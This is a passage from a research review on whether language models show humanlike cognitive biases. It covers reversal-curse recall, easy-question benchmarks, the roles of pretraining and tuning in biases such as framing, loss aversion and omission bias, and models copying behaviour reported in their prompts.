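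The gap is smaller in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the thirteen models tested showed some gap, and letting a model reason before answering narrowed it. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers conclude that models link the two halves of a fact in both directions and have trouble only with recall.

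The multiple-choice result has another explanation. If the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son include Tom Cruise, a model can recall his mother from his name and match her to the question. This requires the fact in only one direction. Reasoning could help similarly by letting the model generate candidates and check each one. The error has become less common in practice, but newer models may be working around it. Fixing it in training is still difficult. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a method that raised a small model's success on reversed facts to only 50%.

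### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that most people find easy, in order to look for the errors that remain in the newest models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into families of one original and three close variants.

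The best five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model is right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest stricter score, 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five could answer at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability completely.

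Random errors explain part of the drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A person who made careless mistakes on 3% of easy questions would show the same drop. In tests for *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), students who answered an identical question twice on the same page, with three others in between, gave matching answers only 92% to 95% of the time. But those were physics questions, and some students may have been guessing.

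The exam also makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models. Models have nearly caught up with people on trick questions in text, and the best models' strangest errors, from a human point of view, now mostly involve images. On SimpleBench, a test of such text questions, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench website has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested.

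### Do these errors show a different kind of cognition?

One argument is that these errors expose an unfamiliar kind of cognition underneath the humanlike answers. *These 5 quirks reveal how AI doesn't think like we do* (Hulick, 2026) presents a version of it for general readers. A question often has only one right answer but many wrong ones, so errors reveal more than correct answers about how a system works. If GPT-4's count depends on how common a number is in text, GPT-4 probably isn't counting as a person does, even when it gets the right answer. By the same reasoning, a model could show the framing effect for reasons unrelated to the human ones.

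The acronym test supports part of this. The number of tokens o1 used shows that first and second letters were not equally easy for it, although its accuracy alone would suggest they were. However, a strange error on one task doesn't prove that everything a model does is strange. People use different processes to recognize a face and to multiply two numbers, and models' processes may vary just as much.

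One reply is that people have many of the same weaknesses in a milder form. They find it harder to recite the alphabet backward than forward. They also correct unlikely sentences without noticing. For example, many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" think the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding a cipher would also sometimes write "own" when the message said "owl". They didn't test people, which they say would be necessary to draw firm conclusions about what is unique to models.

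*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) takes this reply further and argues that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. In one of its questions, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the task is to say where Chicago is now. (It is to Ali's left.) When the researchers retested people on the questions they had missed, their new answers were moderately consistent with their first ones, so some of the human errors were more than random slips.

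The reply is convincing about sensitivity to order in general, but similar effects can have different causes. In surveys, people tend to favor the first options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it. Phi-3-mini's tendency to choose A may come from the letter rather than its position, and renaming the options would test this. The reversal failure is also much more extreme than the human difficulty with backward recall. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people learn a fact well in one direction and not at all in the other.

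Another reply is that some of these errors come from how a model receives its input. A model that reads tokens doesn't receive individual letters as a person does, and one that misreads a picture may still reason correctly from that misreading. People have similar limits, such as the blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which isn't evidence about how they think.

Tokenization could explain much of the sensitivity to misspellings and many of the visual errors, but it doesn't explain the effect of probability. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, it got 99.9% right, so it could identify the letters in those tokens. They also matched replacement words to the originals in number of letters and tokens. GPT-4 showed the same effect when it only had to reverse the order of whole words, succeeding 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence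 and 53% when it was an improbable one. Tokenization can't explain the failure to recall facts in reverse either, since the names are the same in both directions.

Even if models process information differently, they could still have humanlike values. A person with a severe memory disorder may be unable to recall a friend's name but still care about the friend. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could likewise be reluctant to harm either of them. The reversal failure concerns how a model retrieves facts, so it is weak evidence about what the model would choose once it has them.

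Some of the other errors matter more because they affect tests for detecting values. Sensitivity to option labels, for example, produced some of the apparent moral preferences that Oh and Demberg examined. Sensitivity to probability causes a similar problem that is harder to detect. People have written the usual verdicts on familiar moral cases many times, so a model could give those verdicts because they are likely text, just as GPT-4 answered 30 when there were 29 letters. To distinguish this sensitivity from values, researchers would need cases in which the choice that fits human values is not the most likely text.

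## Whether biases come from pretraining or from later tuning

If a model absorbs a bias from human writing, the bias should be there when pretraining ends, before anyone tunes the model to answer questions. Three experiments have tested this. Two found little or no bias before tuning, while the third concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared three pretrained models with tuned versions of the same models on three biases.

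The first was the decoy effect. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Some people prefer the cheaper phone until they see a third, which costs $400 and has a rating of 50. Nobody has a reason to buy the third phone, because the second is cheaper and better, but seeing it makes the second more attractive.

The second was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The only difference in the second pair is that both chances of winning are four times as high, so expected utility theory requires people to choose the same prize in both pairs.

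For these two biases, the score is the share of answers in which the model picks the favored option when the trigger is present, minus the same share when the trigger is absent. For belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones, such as "zint" and "thade". The score is how much more often a model judged an argument correctly when going by the believability of the conclusion would also give the right answer.

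The table shows each score before and after tuning. The decoy effect has two rows because the decoy can favor either the cheaper or the more expensive product.

| Bias | GPT-3 → davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
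| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, expensive product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Scores rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although two of the rises were not statistically significant. In the exception, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make that choice more common.

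Preference tuning may have added to the effect. The certainty score was 0.24 for davinci-002, which had only instruction tuning, and 0.67 for davinci-003, which also had RLHF. This fits Bini and colleagues' conjecture that preference tuning makes choices more humanlike, but OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained these models.

Tuning can also remove a bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) contrasts these results with Hagendorff and colleagues' finding that intuitive errors faded when OpenAI moved from GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

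### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing one model before and after tuning can't show whether the tuning data contained the bias or only brought out something already in the model. In 2025, Itzhak and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by swapping the tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different collections of instructions. OLMo's collection, Tulu-2, consists largely of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's collection, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

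The researchers tuned each pretrained model separately on each collection, using three random seeds per combination. They tested the resulting twelve models and the two original tuned versions for 32 biases. Models tuned on the same collection should have similar biases if those biases came from the tuning data, while models built from the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they came from pretraining.

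The table gives the average scores across seeds for four of the 32 biases, chosen here to show both patterns.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

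Scores on the first three depend on the pretrained model and hardly change with the tuning data. Loss aversion instead depends on the tuning data, appearing in both models after tuning on Tulu-2 and in neither after tuning on Flan. This pattern is uncertain, however, because the original tuned OLMo, which was also tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02.

Itzhak and colleagues wrote each model's scores as a list, called a bias vector, to compare all 32 biases at once. Each vector can be treated as a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases are close together. The question is whether the points group better by pretrained model or by tuning data.

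The main measure is the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group. The model's silhouette is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that models are about as close to the other group as to their own.

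Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data scored 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, about 11% closer than models with different pretraining, which were 1.33 apart. Models with the same tuning data were only about 4% closer than models with different data.

A silhouette score of 0.104 is usually considered low, and the two groups overlap a great deal. But a clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups without using information about their training also scored 0.104, and its groups largely matched the grouping by pretrained model. Pretraining therefore seems to be the main division among these models, though not a sharp one.

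Tuning data mattered too. When the researchers described each model in more detail, using 200 scenario scores for most biases, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.066 and grouping them by tuning data scored 0.034. Both results were statistically significant.

The pattern recurred in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.096, while grouping them by tuning data scored 0.014. This is useful support, but six models are too few for this kind of significance test. They can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best split can't score higher than 95% of random ones.

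### What "pretraining" covers in this test

The swap experiment compares models with each other, not with people, so two models can group together because they share an error that people don't make. On valid arguments, all six of the OLMo models that Itzhak and colleagues tuned had negative belief bias scores, meaning they judged the arguments less accurately when the conclusion was believable than when the argument was about invented things. People show the opposite pattern. Pretraining apparently shaped this tendency, but OLMo can't simply have copied it from human reasoning.

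OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, and any of these differences could affect how a model responds to a question. Llama 2 and Mistral are the same size and have similar architectures, so architecture is a less likely explanation for the result in those models.

The experiment may also miss part of pretraining's influence. If every model learned the same bias to the same degree from any human text, that bias would add nothing to the distance between OLMo and T5. The clustering test detects only differences between the two pretrained models, but the biases that all models would share are the most relevant to inheritance from human text.

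Finally, the tuned models only approximated the original tuned versions. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a relatively small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Across the biases, the average scores of these models correlated with those of the originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.44 on framing, close to the OLMo models, while its three approximations averaged 0.11. With fuller tuning, the models might therefore have grouped less clearly by pretraining for some biases.

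### Moral dilemmas before and after tuning

In the third experiment (their Study 4), Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of omission bias and the tendency to answer "no" by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed both biases strongly and the other two versions showed neither.

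Centaur was tuned on questions and answers but did not show the biases. This suggests that they come from something specific to making a chatbot, such as the examples that developers choose or the answers that raters reward, rather than from question-and-answer tuning in general.

Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior had induced the biases. He added that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such problems. With the yes–no bias, for example, a rater who sees one sensible reply advising against leaving a job can't know that the model would have advised leaving if the question had been about staying.

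The paper's wording is more cautious than Maier's. The abstract says the biases "likely arise" from tuning for chatbot applications, and the significance statement refers to "some evidence". The comparison covers one model family and can't show which kind of tuning was responsible, because the chatbot version went through several. Lee and colleagues also point out that the measure of omission bias relies on only 13 pairs of scenarios.

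Centaur was tuned to predict people's choices, and people showed omission bias in the moral dilemmas of Study 1. A model that predicted them well should have shown some of this bias on the same dilemmas. Either the bias was too small to detect in the scenarios used for this comparison, or Centaur does not predict this kind of moral choice accurately.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) found a similar change in Llama. It used 20 decision scenarios, each with one option that fit the values developers train for. The pretrained model favored that option in 10 scenarios, the instruction-tuned version in 19, and a commercial GPT model in all 20. The paper concludes that the pretrained model had no general lean either way and that tuning created one.

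Huang found opposite leans in newer tuned models, toward "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and toward "yes" in GPT-5.4 mini. These are also hard to trace to human text, because a lean that came from human writing should usually point the same way across models. Different tuning choices could more easily produce opposite leans, though Huang tested no pretrained models.

### Whether the results conflict

The conclusions seem to conflict because the experiments measured different things. *Instructed to Bias* and Study 4 measured how a model changes when developers tune it, while the swap experiment tested why tuned models differ from each other.

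Suppose that OLMo and T5 both score zero on the framing effect before tuning, and that afterwards OLMo scores about 0.5 and T5 about 0.1, whichever tuning data researchers use. Researchers would be right to conclude from a before-and-after comparison that the bias appeared with tuning, and from a swap experiment that its strength depended on the pretrained model. Pretraining would determine which biases a model is prone to, and tuning would determine whether and how strongly they appear.

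The scores in the swap study are consistent with this account. Itzhak and colleagues tabulated results from before tuning for three biases. On these, the pretrained models scored between −0.03 and 0.09, and the tuned versions scored between −0.32 and 0.53. They describe pretraining as the source of a "latent bias" that tuning makes visible.

The experiment's design assumes that a latent bias exists, so the results can't confirm it. Pretraining may instead give a model more general traits that affect how it learns from instruction tuning, such as how well it handles probabilities or how closely it reads a long scenario. Two models could then develop different biases from the same tuning data even if neither had a latent bias beforehand.

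The experiments also covered different biases. The 32 biases in the swap study included neither omission bias nor the tendency to answer "no". The closest was status quo bias, where scores varied widely with the random seed. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with three different seeds. Even if pretraining largely determines a model's susceptibility to framing, its caution in moral dilemmas could still come from tuning.

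### Too noisy to show a bias

A test might also miss a pretrained model's bias, because the model may not answer the question at all. Itzhak and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by listing the possible answers and measuring the probability the pretrained model assigned to each, while tuned models wrote their answers.

The pretrained GPT-3's scores are almost no evidence of whether it would be biased if it responded to the content of the questions. In the decoy test, it chose the last option almost every time. The test presented the options in every order, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the favored product in half of the questions with two options and a third of those with three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, and GPT-3's two scores were −0.15 and −0.17. The certainty test always had two options, so the same habit would give a score of exactly zero, which is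 what GPT-3 scored.

Belief bias scores have the same weakness. A model that calls every argument valid, or that guesses, is equally accurate on arguments about real and invented things, so it scores zero. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a model reasons without bias or that it isn't reasoning about the question.

One result suggests that the format did hide a bias. The researchers added a few examples of unrelated choices to the prompt, such as between a white shirt and a black one, to show the model what an answer looks like. The pretrained Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that the tuned version scored without examples. The examples contained no gambles, so they are unlikely to have taught the model the certainty effect. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

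Pretrained models have shown humanlike biases in other tests. *Instructed to Bias* cites an earlier version of Lampinen and colleagues' work, which found belief bias in a pretrained model. Hu and colleagues had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". Most of these models were pretrained, although further training on partisan tweets could strengthen their bias. Sentence completion is a fairer test of pretrained models than a questionnaire because it is what they learn to do.

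Noise could explain why the pretrained Llama showed no omission bias in Study 4. This is less likely because Centaur, which had learned to respond to experimental questions, didn't show the bias either. A stronger test would give the pretrained model examples of the answer format, balanced between "yes" and "no" and between acting and not acting. If its answers clearly depended on the details of each dilemma but still showed no omission bias, the evidence that the bias comes from tuning would be much stronger.

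### Which version predicts people better

Two studies from 2026 compared pretrained and tuned models by measuring how well each predicts what people do. This avoids relying on a few famous questions, but a model can predict people's choices without making the same choices itself.

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected records of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. The models received each record as a transcript, including the instructions, the answer format and the person's earlier answers, and assigned probabilities to the person's next response.

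Pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families nearly always predicted people better than their tuned versions. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same period, the pretrained models became better at predicting people.

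This seems to contradict *Instructed to Bias*, where tuning made models more humanlike. Part of the explanation is that a model can show a large bias and still predict people's choices poorly. Suppose 80% of people choose the sure $3,000. Binz and colleagues penalize a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's choice. A model that gives the sure option a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61, or about 0.93. A model that gives it only 60% has an average penalty of about 0.59. The first model looks more biased but predicts people less accurately, because it is nearly certain about a choice on which people disagree.

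Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable answers matched people's choices less often after tuning. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because greater certainty alone wouldn't change which answer is most probable. The researchers suggest that pretrained models capture some of the heuristics behind human decisions, and that training in reasoning then replaces these with correct answers. The gap between pretrained and tuned models was largest on reasoning and language tasks, which fits this suggestion, but they did not test it directly.

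Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether pretrained or tuned models better predict human decisions depends on the task. They compared 120 pairs of pretrained and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The pretrained model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In these games, people may retaliate against the other player or return a favor.

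In single-round games, the tuned models predicted human choices better than the pretrained ones about four times as often as the reverse, and in choices between lotteries about twice as often. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves predictions toward what people should do, which makes them more accurate when people mostly act that way. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, and so was human behavior. The lottery result is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning teaches models human irrationality.

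The lottery result may also differ from Binz and colleagues' findings because Shapira and colleagues used correlation as their measure. Correlation is high when a model correctly predicts where a choice is more popular, even if its predictions are overconfident.

Their study also confirms that format matters for pretrained models. They had to drop some prompts written in ordinary language because the pretrained models gave so little probability to any valid answer. If a model gives "accept" 0.2% and "reject" 0.1%, rescaling turns these into 67% and 33%, which looks like a preference even though 99.7% of the probability went to other text. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model gave valid answers less than 80% of the probability on average. Without such a check, researchers could easily mistake noise for a preference, or for the lack of one.

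### Following a bias through training

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training, which let researchers see when a bias appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used more than 780 checkpoints to study social stereotypes. It compared the probabilities a model gave to paired sentences, such as one saying Italy is full of lazy people and one saying it is full of diligent people. A score of 50% means the model favors the stereotype in half the pairs.

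In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in stereotyping came within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. Stereotyping then changed little through the rest of pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Models also favored a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often in their pretraining text. This correlation appeared within the first few thousand training steps.

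Yahia and colleagues then tested whether tuning changed how models represent stereotypes internally. They added noise to the model's input for a word such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original activations one at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. Activations from the pretrained version restored the preference in the tuned version about as well as the tuned version's own did, and vice versa, which suggests that tuning left the association mostly intact.

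Twenty-five models pretrained on different mixtures and selections of text showed a similar overall pattern of stereotypes, although particular types varied. On one benchmark, a model trained on a collection called Dolma favored the stereotype in 61.0% of cases, and a model trained on a different collection did so in 61.9%. If models learn similar stereotypes from most large collections of human text, a swap between two pretrained models would tend to miss these biases because both models would share them.

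This is the clearest evidence that pretraining can give a model a human bias, but the test measures stereotypes as associations between words. Training on text prediction directly rewards a model for learning such associations. A reluctance to cause harm or a dislike of losses has to affect choices, and a model could know which words go together without choosing accordingly. The test also relies on the probability of whole sentences, so it would miss the change if a chatbot learned to avoid stereotypes in its answers but kept the associations.

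Biases in choice are harder to track this way. Yahia and colleagues also tried a test that required models to answer questions, but the early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, even with five examples in the prompt. Without a valid answer to a question about the flu vaccine, researchers can't measure whether a model favors acting or doing nothing.

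## Copying human behavior described in text

A model could give the same answers as people without sharing any of their preferences. It may repeat the usual result of a famous experiment that it learned from its training text, or it may copy whatever behavior a text reports, even if that behavior gives it no reason to do the same.

### Knowing the experiment

Language models have learned a lot about the materials psychologists use. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

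Models recognize ordinary studies less often. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning. They also showed some models the materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title of the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. How close a model came to the right title was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's. Memory of the studies could still have influenced the answers, because a model can remember a finding without remembering the title.

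Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, though it overestimated their size. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. GPT-4 could still have learned how people respond partly from older experiments.

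### Changing names and details

If a model has memorized a puzzle, changing details that don't affect the logic should change its answers. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) call a model token-biased if such changes shift its answers in a predictable direction.

In one test, models answered 500 new conjunction problems twice, once after a solved example using the original Linda problem and once after a similar example about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example. If the choice of example made no difference, these 123 problems should split about evenly. The test statistic is (13 − 110) ÷ √123, or about −8.7, and chance alone rarely produces a value below −2. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower after the Bob example. Mistral Large's accuracy dropped by 54 points, while GPT-4o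 showed no drop when it answered directly and an 8-point drop when it reasoned step by step.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the name, but the examples differ in other ways. Bob has a different biography, and his job fits it, whereas Linda's job as a bank teller doesn't fit hers. The correct option comes first in the Linda example, as it does in most of the templates for the test problems, but second in the Bob example. Unless the researchers shuffled the options afterwards, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would do better after the Linda example.

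Other changes to the problems were smaller. One puzzle asks how many races it takes to find the fastest of 25 horses when only five can run at a time. GPT-4 and Claude solved it less often when it used other animals, such as bunnies, instead of horses. Most models also judged syllogisms less accurately when "all" and "some" were replaced with equivalent wording, such as "a subset of".

Some of what Jiang and colleagues count as token bias is normal human behavior. One problem describes Kai, a community leader who cares about preserving his culture. It asks whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or to be one who also takes part in cultural preservation organizations. In another version, the extra detail is that he learns to play the ukulele. Across 400 such problems, GPT-4 Turbo got 357 wrong with the fitting detail and right with the irrelevant one, and only 7 the other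 way around. But people also commit the conjunction fallacy because the added detail fits the description, so this result is not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had memorized anything.

### Naming the experiment

In the Linda test, a familiar text may have helped models avoid a human error, but familiarity can also lead them to make one. Bose ran classic experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with either the textbook materials or newly invented ones. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented it as a routine task. The table shows the results for prompts without a persona.

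| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | New, unnamed | New, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong majority | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing effect, in percentage points | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost effect, in percentage points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When gpt-oss-120B followed the majority, it sometimes stated the correct answer first and then explained that it was going along with the group, so it evidently hadn't misjudged the lines. It may have been imitating the expected behavior of a participant in that experiment, or treating the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming an experiment doesn't always have this effect, since the sunk cost bias never appeared.

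The framing effect was larger in the new scenario than in the disease problem, so gpt-oss-120B wasn't just repeating the published percentages. It could still have reproduced the general pattern that framing experiments find, a gap between gain and loss wording. Bose suggests giving experiments the wrong name to see whether a model follows the name or the task, but has not yet run this test. The framing result also comes from only two scenarios, one from textbooks and one new.

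### What a drop in the effect shows

When a bias shrinks on new material, memory of the familiar version may have been partly responsible, but the new version may also be harder or cue the biased answer less strongly. Avena and colleagues left the two-envelope paradox out of their comparison of famous and disguised problems because their changes had made it harder. In Bose's conformity test, Llama models misread the invented symbols up to 10% of the time even with no majority to follow.

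People also find some tasks easier when the content is familiar, as with the card task about drinking ages. A drop in a model's performance on new items is therefore a sign of nonhuman reasoning only if people do better on the same items. Most of these studies didn't test people on those items.

A bias can also be stronger on new material for reasons unrelated to memory of an experiment. An anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical estimate of real quantities it had learned, but its estimates of invented quantities were very close to the anchor. Using the anchor was arguably reasonable there, because the model had no other information about the invented quantities.

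Models gave many biased answers to new scenarios that Knipper and colleagues wrote with psychologists, so the models can't only be reciting answers to famous problems. But this doesn't establish that they have a preference. A model trained on hundreds of reports of loss aversion could learn the general pattern and apply it to a new gamble.

### Tenits and Tanas

A model may reproduce a human bias without knowing any experiment on it if the model tends to copy behavior described in the text it is given. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, running each model 100 times in each condition.

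In Study 1, the models read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, giving up money to have Tenits. The other version reversed the currencies. The models then stated their own preferences between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and the sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 of one currency.

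The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people preferred. When the sure amount was 10, following this preference didn't reduce the payoff, and the models did so in 37.5% of runs. When it was 5, following the preference halved the payoff, and the share fell to 17%. Yechiam and Tarabeih note that this copying isn't necessarily irrational, because people might have a good reason for liking one currency.

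Study 2 removed that justification by changing the numbers. People preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who thinks the currencies are equal would choose the larger amount, so these choices don't show which currency people like. The models still favored Tenits. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, similar to that in Study 1, for which the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82. In every run the researchers reviewed, ChatGPT-4o inferred that people liked the chosen currency better.

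The wording of the prompts may have encouraged the models to infer that people favor Tenits. In both studies, the models read that people "tend to treat [the currencies] differently" before they saw the choices. A reader who believes this must guess which currency people favor, and Tenits is the natural guess because people prefer them in every example. Neither study had human participants, so it is unclear whether people would have made the same inference.

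### Copying reported loss aversion

The next two studies used coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost a different amount for a loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated the loss-aversion parameter λ from the point where a model stopped accepting. Suppose it accepts a toss that could lose $4 but refuses one that could lose $5. The gain is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times the loss in the toss it accepts and 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 times the loss in the toss it refuses. Its λ should lie between these values, so the researchers take their average:

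λ = (1.5 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 1.35.

The measure is coarse. A model that chooses only by average payoff should accept a possible loss of $5 and be indifferent at $6. If it rejects the bet at $6, its measured λ is 1.1, even though it has no loss aversion.

In Study 3, the models read about an invented experiment in which people had faced the same tosses. In some versions the participants were loss averse, and in others they were gain seeking, meaning they took even bets and some slightly worse ones. The number of participants was either 43 or 10,583. The table shows the average λ of the choices the models made after reading.

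| Reported behavior | ChatGPT-4o, 43 people | ChatGPT-4o, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The size of the experiment made no significant difference, though it should matter to a careful reader. If 60% of 43 people refuse a toss, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the wider population could be evenly split. With 10,583 people, the margin is about one point. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the copying is shallow. But 60% is the best estimate in both cases, even if it is less certain in the smaller one.

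Qwen probably gave the majority's answer to each toss, regardless of how many people were in the experiment. Most of the loss-averse participants refused once the possible loss reached $4, and they split evenly at $3. A model that accepts at $3 and refuses at $4 has a λ of (6/3 + 6/4) ÷ 2, or 1.75. Most of the gain-seeking participants accepted a possible loss of $6 and refused $7, which gives (6/6 + 6/7) ÷ 2, or 0.93. Qwen's averages nearly match both figures.

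Study 4 replaced the invented experiment with real research. The models read the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, which reported average λ values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then chose whether to accept the tosses. ChatGPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after the abstract reporting the strongest loss aversion and 1.04 after the one reporting the weakest. A model that stops accepting tosses when the possible loss reaches $4 would score close to 1.79. Qwen's λ changed less, to 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. When ChatGPT-4o read those two papers in full, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08.

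Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a model may copy the bias even from a paper that treats it as an error.

### From the prompt to training

One instruction in Study 4 makes that conclusion less certain. The models were given an abstract summarizing how strongly people dislike losses and told to answer "using *only* the information provided", so a model that based its choices on the abstract was following instructions. The runs without an abstract didn't have this instruction. In Bini and colleagues' test, however, a summary of human mistakes made the models' choices more humanlike even though the prompt told them to avoid those mistakes, so obedience can't explain that result.

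A larger limitation is that in all four studies, the behavior that the models copied was in the prompt, so the studies don't show how biases originate in training. Training on reports of loss aversion teaches a model to predict such reports, but it may not change what the model chooses when there is no report in the prompt. ChatGPT-4o's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of loss aversion, yet without an abstract in the prompt, its λ was about what a model with no loss aversion would score. Researchers could test the effect of training directly by training two copies of a pretrained model, one with such reports and one without, then offering both the same gambles.

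Both models date from 2024, and newer models more often calculate the value of a gamble. Copying was also easy to reduce in ChatGPT-4o. When it answered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the reported behavior affected its choices only where the gain and loss were equal, so copying did not change the average payoff.

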